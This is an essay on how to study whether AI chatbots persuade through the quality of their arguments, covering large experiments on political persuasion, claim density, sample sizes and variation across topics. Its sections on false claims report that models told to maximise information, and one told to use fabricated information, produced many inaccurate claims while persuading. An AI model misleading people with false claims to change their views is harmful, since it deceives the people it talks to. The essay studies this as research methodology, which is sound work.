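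Immigration matters to many Americans, but a participant's opinion of visa rules will rarely affect their own life. Some participants will skim the messages, and others will defend a position they have held for years. Neither group is well suited to testing whether an AI persuades through reasons. If strong and weak AI messages persuade them equally, the null result may be due to how they would have read a message from anyone.

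Skimming a message that has no personal consequences can be as sensible as relying on cues in the way O'Keefe defends, but it leaves people more vulnerable to bad arguments.

Low involvement also makes a null result more likely because smaller effects are harder to detect. In Missouri, the effect of argument quality was about 3.3 times as large for the exam next year as for the distant one, so detecting the smaller effect would take about eleven times as many people.

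Researchers could borrow the exam design by choosing an issue that affects people as paid participants. For example, they could present arguments for a rule that lets survey companies withhold payment for careless answers, and vary whether the company is considering the rule for next month or for some time in the next decade. If argument quality affects persuasion for the imminent rule but not the remote one, the arguments differ enough in quality for participants to notice, so the null result for the remote rule probably reflects a lack of motivation.

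Ratings of the arguments are not a substitute for such a test. In recent experiments with 395 students, those with high personal involvement rated arguments as stronger. The arguments differed in whether they appealed to positive, negative or no particular emotions, so the finding shows that involved students gave higher ratings in general, not that they were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. This creates a practical problem for pretests, because average ratings from involved people may not carry over to a main study with uninvolved people.

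### Adding messages written by people

Changing the issue shows whether an audience is motivated, but not whether an AI makes that audience less careful. Testing that requires a comparison with human-written messages, which the experiments by Argyle and colleagues did not include. Each participant would read strong or weak messages written by either an AI or people, on the same issue and in the same format. The table shows what each combination of results would suggest.

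| | AI messages: quality matters | AI messages: quality doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Human messages: quality matters** | People weigh the reasons in both | Something about the AI messages weakens the effect of quality |
| **Human messages: quality doesn't matter** | The AI messages make the difference easier to see | People weren't thinking, or couldn't tell the arguments apart |

A study without human-written messages can't be placed in a row of the table. If its result is null, it could belong in either cell on the right, and only the upper cell gives any support to the claim that the AI stopped people from thinking.

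Even the result in the upper right cell could occur because an AI may write better weak arguments than a person does. To prevent this, the researchers could give the AI and the human writers the same list of strong and weak arguments, then ask independent judges whether the gap in quality between strong and weak messages is the same for both. They would also have to decide what to tell readers about who wrote each message. Using the same label for all the messages tests the effect of the writing alone, while accurate labels test the combined effect of the writing and the reader's beliefs about AI.

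Researchers should fill in the table by testing the interaction, not by checking which of the two quality effects is significant. The closest existing comparison is the quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the truth of an answer mattered less when the persuader was GPT-5 than when it was a human, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of people such a study needs depends heavily on the issue it uses. Suppose argument quality matters for human messages but not at all for AI ones. If the human effect were as large as in Missouri for the exam next year, the study would need only about 26 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. If it were as small as for the distant exam, the study would need about 280 per group. The figure of 26 is surely too optimistic, because the 20-site replication found a difference of only 0.37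 in ratings of the exam arguments, even though the students read about their own university. An effect of that size would require about 230 people per group. If quality mattered half as much for AI messages as for human ones, each of these sample sizes would be four times as large.

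## Persuasion across 707 political issues

Most of the experiments so far used one topic or a handful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used 707, and found that chatbots persuaded best when they made many factual claims. Their averages cover a wide range of British politics. But they counted the claims without judging how well each one supported the conclusion, so people may have weighed the evidence or just been impressed by the amount of it.

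### Eight ways to persuade

The three studies collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, usually discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control groups had no persuasive conversation. The studies randomly assigned each participant an issue, a model, and one of eight prompts that told the model how to persuade.

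| Prompt | Gain over basic prompt, all studies | Gain over basic prompt, Study 3 | Claims per conversation, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give many facts and much evidence | 2.3 | 2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mega: choose freely among all the strategies | 1.4 | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate: argue as in Parliament | 1.3 | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
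| Moral reframing: appeal to the user's values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the user's views first | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |
| Basic: "be as persuasive as you can" | | | 4.3 |

With the information prompt, the models moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to the control groups, compared with 8.3 points for the basic prompt.

### Assigned prompts and counted claims

Participants received their prompts at random, so the differences between prompts are causal effects. The number of claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, depended on what the model wrote and was not assigned. Across the averages for the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

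Other differences between the prompts could explain this pattern, though differences between participants can't. For example, a model that spends its first few messages asking about the user's views makes fewer claims and also starts arguing later.

The norms prompt fits the pattern badly. In Study 3 it produced 7.6 more claims than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added 2.3 points (calculated here), but the norms prompt was 0.9 points less persuasive. Claims about what other people think may be less persuasive than claims about what a policy would achieve.

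The number of claims also explains little of the benefit of reward modelling, in which a second model predicts which of several possible replies will persuade most and the chatbot sends that one. Reward modelling made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points (calculated here).

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
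| The information prompt beat the basic one by 2.3 points | Random assignment |
| Giving the model personal data about the user added 0.4 points | Random assignment |
| Reward modelling added 2.3 points to open-source models | Random assignment |
| A conversation beat a 200-word message by 2.9 points (GPT-4o) and 3.6 (GPT-4.5) | Random assignment |
| Tenfold more training computation went with 1.6 points more persuasion | People randomly assigned, but the models differed in other ways too |
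| Each extra claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion | Correlation across prompts |
| Inaccurate claims added no persuasion beyond their number | Correlation across conditions |

The advantage of conversation may be compatible with Argyle and colleagues' finding that a conversation with GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a single message. Conversations with GPT-4o were about 40 to 50% more persuasive than a single message. The same relative advantage would be 1 to 2 points (calculated here) in Argyle's experiments, where effects were 2.5 to 4 points. That is close to the smallest difference those experiments could reliably detect.

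### False claims

The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Accuracy fell when models received the information prompt. The next table compares that prompt with the other seven in Study 3. The gains for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and their intervals, are calculated here from the published coefficients.

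| Model | Claims per conversation, other prompts and information prompt | Share accurate, other prompts and information prompt | Gain in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2.9 and 10.9 | 90% and 84% | 1.9 (0.7 to 3.0) |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 and 22.3 | 82% and 72% | 5.0 (3.7 to 6.3) |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 and 35.3 | 73% and 45% | 2.8 (0.8 to 4.8) |

Grok-3 added the most claims but gained less than GPT-4.5, perhaps because so many of its claims were false. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.08).

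A regression across all the conditions in Study 3 supports the same conclusion. Each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only about 0.01 (calculated here from two coefficients). But a follow-up by an overlapping team, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Neither analysis isolates the effect of a false claim, because conditions with many false claims usually also differed in model or prompt.

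In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of false claims by telling the open-source model Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Persuasion changed by −0.7 points (interval −1.7 to 0.3). The researchers take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasive prompting rather than a cause of its success. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if false claims persuaded nobody, an increase that small would reduce a 10-point effect by only about a quarter of a point (calculated here). Because the instruction barely changed accuracy, the null result is weak evidence about how people respond to false claims.

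### Evidence or a cue

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) sees the density result as good news for human rationality. He argues that chatbots persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, rather than with magic words. Techniques from psychology, such as moral reframing, did worse than facts. He accepts that models can mislead people with false claims, but expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable.

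In the *Just the Facts* experiment, removing nearly all the evidence reduced a chatbot's persuasive effect by about two thirds, which supports the idea that evidence matters to persuasion. But it could matter because people evaluate it or because a large amount of it looks impressive.

The second possibility has a long history. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) suggested that people learn to treat length as a sign of strength, because strong cases tend to be longer than weak ones in everyday experience. They first had 120 students list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done to preserve it. A week or two later, each student read an interview that gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words each) or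 short (about 70 to 80). The long versions made essentially the same points as the short ones, and pretest participants rated both lengths as about equally strong.

| Students' knowledge of the topic | Effect of long over short | Effect of strong over weak |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The effects are in points on a 15-point scale (calculated here from the group averages). Longer messages persuaded the students who had little to say about the topic, and stronger arguments persuaded those who had a lot to say. The evidence is fairly weak because each group had only 8 to 14 students and the test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant (*p* < 0.17). The students with little knowledge also rated the strong arguments as far more valid than the weak ones (about 10.5 against 6.4 out of 15), but this did not make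 them more likely to agree.

A chatbot that makes 22 claims in nine minutes could benefit from the same rule. Most participants will know little about most of the 707 issues, and few can check a statistic in the middle of a conversation. In the follow-up study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. This doesn't prove that people relied on a cue, because a person who carefully weighs a convincing false statistic will also find it persuasive.

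The follow-up also limited some AI persuaders to human speed and message length, which cut their claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which counts against length alone as the cue. But the number of claims can itself be a cue, and the follow-up acknowledges that its data can't separate this from the effect of added evidence.

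The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed by careful thought last longer than those formed by a cue, so how long the effects last might help to show which was responsible. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, the effect of talking to GPT-4o fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 after a month, while the effect of a static message fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The extra effect of conversation had almost disappeared, which fits a cue, although the interval for the remaining difference runs from about −1.7 to 1.9 (calculated here). In the follow-up, AI persuaders kept 14% of their effect after five to ten months and human persuaders kept 5%, which fits a cue less well. In both comparisons, the conditions differed in much more than the number of claims.

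### Separating quality from quantity

To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to vary the number of claims and their quality independently. A chatbot could make either 5 or 20 claims, all rated strong or all rated weak by independent experts, using the same total number of words. The opinion gains below are invented.

| | 5 claims | 20 claims, if people weigh evidence | 20 claims, if number is a cue |
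|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claims | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Weak claims | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The two readings make different predictions about adding weak claims, which should help only if people are persuaded by the number of claims. A third possibility, mentioned in the follow-up, is that more claims make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. This also predicts little benefit from adding weak claims, so it is closer to Stafford's reading.

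The strong row is the same under both readings, so an experiment that used only good claims could not distinguish them. Researchers would need to test the interaction, which is 4 points under the first reading and zero under the second. If ratings varied as much as in the free-bus example, they would need about 1,200 people in each of the four groups for 80% power. To support the second reading, they would also need an equivalence test. They could test length as well by adding wordier versions of the same claims, as Wood and colleagues did.

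Without such an experiment, density can't be treated as a measure of argument quality. A chatbot could argue for free buses with one well-designed comparison of towns, or with fifteen true facts about engines and timetables that have no bearing on fares. The second argument would be denser but much worse. Some good arguments, such as an appeal to fairness, contain no checkable claims. The information prompt also called for both high-quality evidence and a lot of it, so either could explain its success.

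### Why one topic is not enough

The density study's range of topics gives it a great advantage over most research on argument quality. The effect of quality can differ between topics, depending on factors such as how much people know, how firmly they hold their opinions and how much the issue affects them personally. An experiment on one topic estimates the effect only for that topic, however many people take part.

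Suppose that the true quality effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of τ. Researchers draw *K* topics at random from a long list and divide *N* people equally among the topics and between strong and weak messages. Each person reads one message, and individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of σ. Within a topic, each version has *N*/(2*K*) readers, so the difference between the two averages has a sampling variance of 4σ²*K*/*N*. Averaging over *K* topics divides this by *K*. The variance of the estimated average effect is therefore

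variance = τ²/*K* + 4σ²/*N*

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. The first term, which comes from the choice of topics, shrinks only when researchers add topics.

Suppose σ is 25 points, as in the free-bus example, the average quality effect is 4 points, and τ is 3. The table gives the margin of error for the average effect across all topics, which is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

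| | 1,200 people | 12,000 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 topic | ±6.5 | ±5.9 | ±5.9 |
| 30 topics | ±3.0 | ±1.4 | ±1.1 |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the estimate of the general effect if a study covers only one topic. A study of 1,200 people across 30 topics gives a better estimate than a single-topic study of any size.

The results of a single-topic study don't reveal this problem. With 12,000 people, its ordinary confidence interval would be the estimate plus or minus 0.9 points, which covers only sampling error. That interval is correct for the topic studied but far too narrow for topics in general. In this example, about one topic in six has a true effect below 1 point. Researchers who happened to choose one of those could run a large, careful experiment, find almost no effect of argument quality, and wrongly conclude that the AI's reasons don't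 matter.

### How much topics differ

Hackenburg and colleagues break down their effects by model, prompt and training method, but not by issue. Their design suits averages much better than comparisons between issues. Study 3 had 19,812 responses for 697 issues, or about 28 per issue, divided among several models and all eight prompts. They took topics from the polling company YouGov, had GPT-4o write more, and removed unsuitable ones, so the issues aren't a random sample of everything people argue about. The results therefore apply to political statements of that kind, and may not apply to medical advice or shopping.

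The follow-up gives some idea of how much effects vary across issues. AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. That range is typical of ten values with a standard deviation of about 2 points (calculated here), though part of the spread is sampling error. The effect of argument quality could vary more or less than AI's advantage does.

The number of factual claims a chatbot makes also varies by topic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 of the same issues and counted between 69 and 487 claims per issue. If the 1,500 conversations were spread evenly across issues, that is about 3 to 19 claims per conversation (calculated here). Comparing conversations that contain many claims with those that contain few is therefore partly a comparison of topics, unless the analysis adjusts for topic. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison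 of prompts avoids this problem because random assignment distributed the issues across the prompts.

A result that holds across many issues may not hold for a different outcome. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an information-heavy prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the least effective at changing behaviour, such as signing a petition.

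### When party conflict drowns out the arguments

Context can change the effect of argument quality even when the topic stays the same. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans arguments for and against offshore drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments on each side, whether participants learned the parties' positions, and whether the text described the parties as far apart or fairly close.

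People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties did not seem far apart. When the parties seemed polarised, people followed their own party much more, argument strength mattered much less, and people were more confident in the opinions they formed. The arguments were the same in both settings, so differences between arguments can't explain why the effect of strength shrank.

An AI experiment on a polarised issue could show no effect of argument quality if participants knew which party supports the policy, either beforehand or because the chatbot mentioned it. Strong and weak arguments might then persuade them about equally, whoever wrote them.

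It is also unclear how general this finding is, because it comes from two issues. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Learning that their party's leader disagreed with a message changed people's opinions but didn't make the message noticeably less effective. They tested whether messages worked at all and did not compare strong with weak ones, so the two studies don't directly conflict. Still, their results make it risky to assume that party loyalty always overrides arguments.

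### Reporting the spread

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found similarly inconsistent effects when they reviewed meta-analyses of message design choices, such as whether to stress the gains from acting or the losses from failing to act. The average effects were small, and results varied so much that a choice that helped on average could easily do nothing or backfire in the next application. Specifying the conditions under which a choice should work did not solve this problem. Replacing bad reasons with good ones is a bigger change than reframing a benefit, so argument-quality effects may be larger, but researchers have no grounds for assuming that they are more consistent.

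The effects of Hackenburg and colleagues' prompts also varied between sets of conversations. Storytelling was 0.75 points more persuasive than the basic prompt in one set and 0.80 points less persuasive in another. The information prompt was the most persuasive in the three sets that used the broad list of issues, but the debate prompt was in the set that used only ten issues. The sets also used different models, and some of these differences could be due to chance.

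Researchers can address this problem by sampling topics and messages as deliberately as they sample participants. They can define the range of topics they want to generalise to, draw a few dozen at random, and write at least two pairs of strong and weak messages for each. With only one pair, they can't tell whether a small effect means that argument quality matters little on that topic or that the two messages differed too little in quality. A chatbot that writes new messages for each conversation provides some of this variety automatically, but researchers should still check that its strong arguments are better than its weak ones on each topic.

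They should then report both the average effect and how much it varies across topics. Estimating the variation takes more people than estimating the average. In the example with 30 topics and 1,200 people, the effect measured for each topic would have a standard error of 7.9 points, too large to detect a true standard deviation of 3 points. With 12,000 people, the standard error would be 2.5 points, small enough to estimate the variation roughly.

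A prediction interval shows the range where the effect for a new topic is likely to fall. With 30 topics and 12,000 people, the confidence interval for the average effect would run from about 2.6 to 5.4 points, while the prediction interval would run from about −2 to 10. Strong arguments would clearly do better than weak ones on average, but they would do no better on about one topic in eleven.
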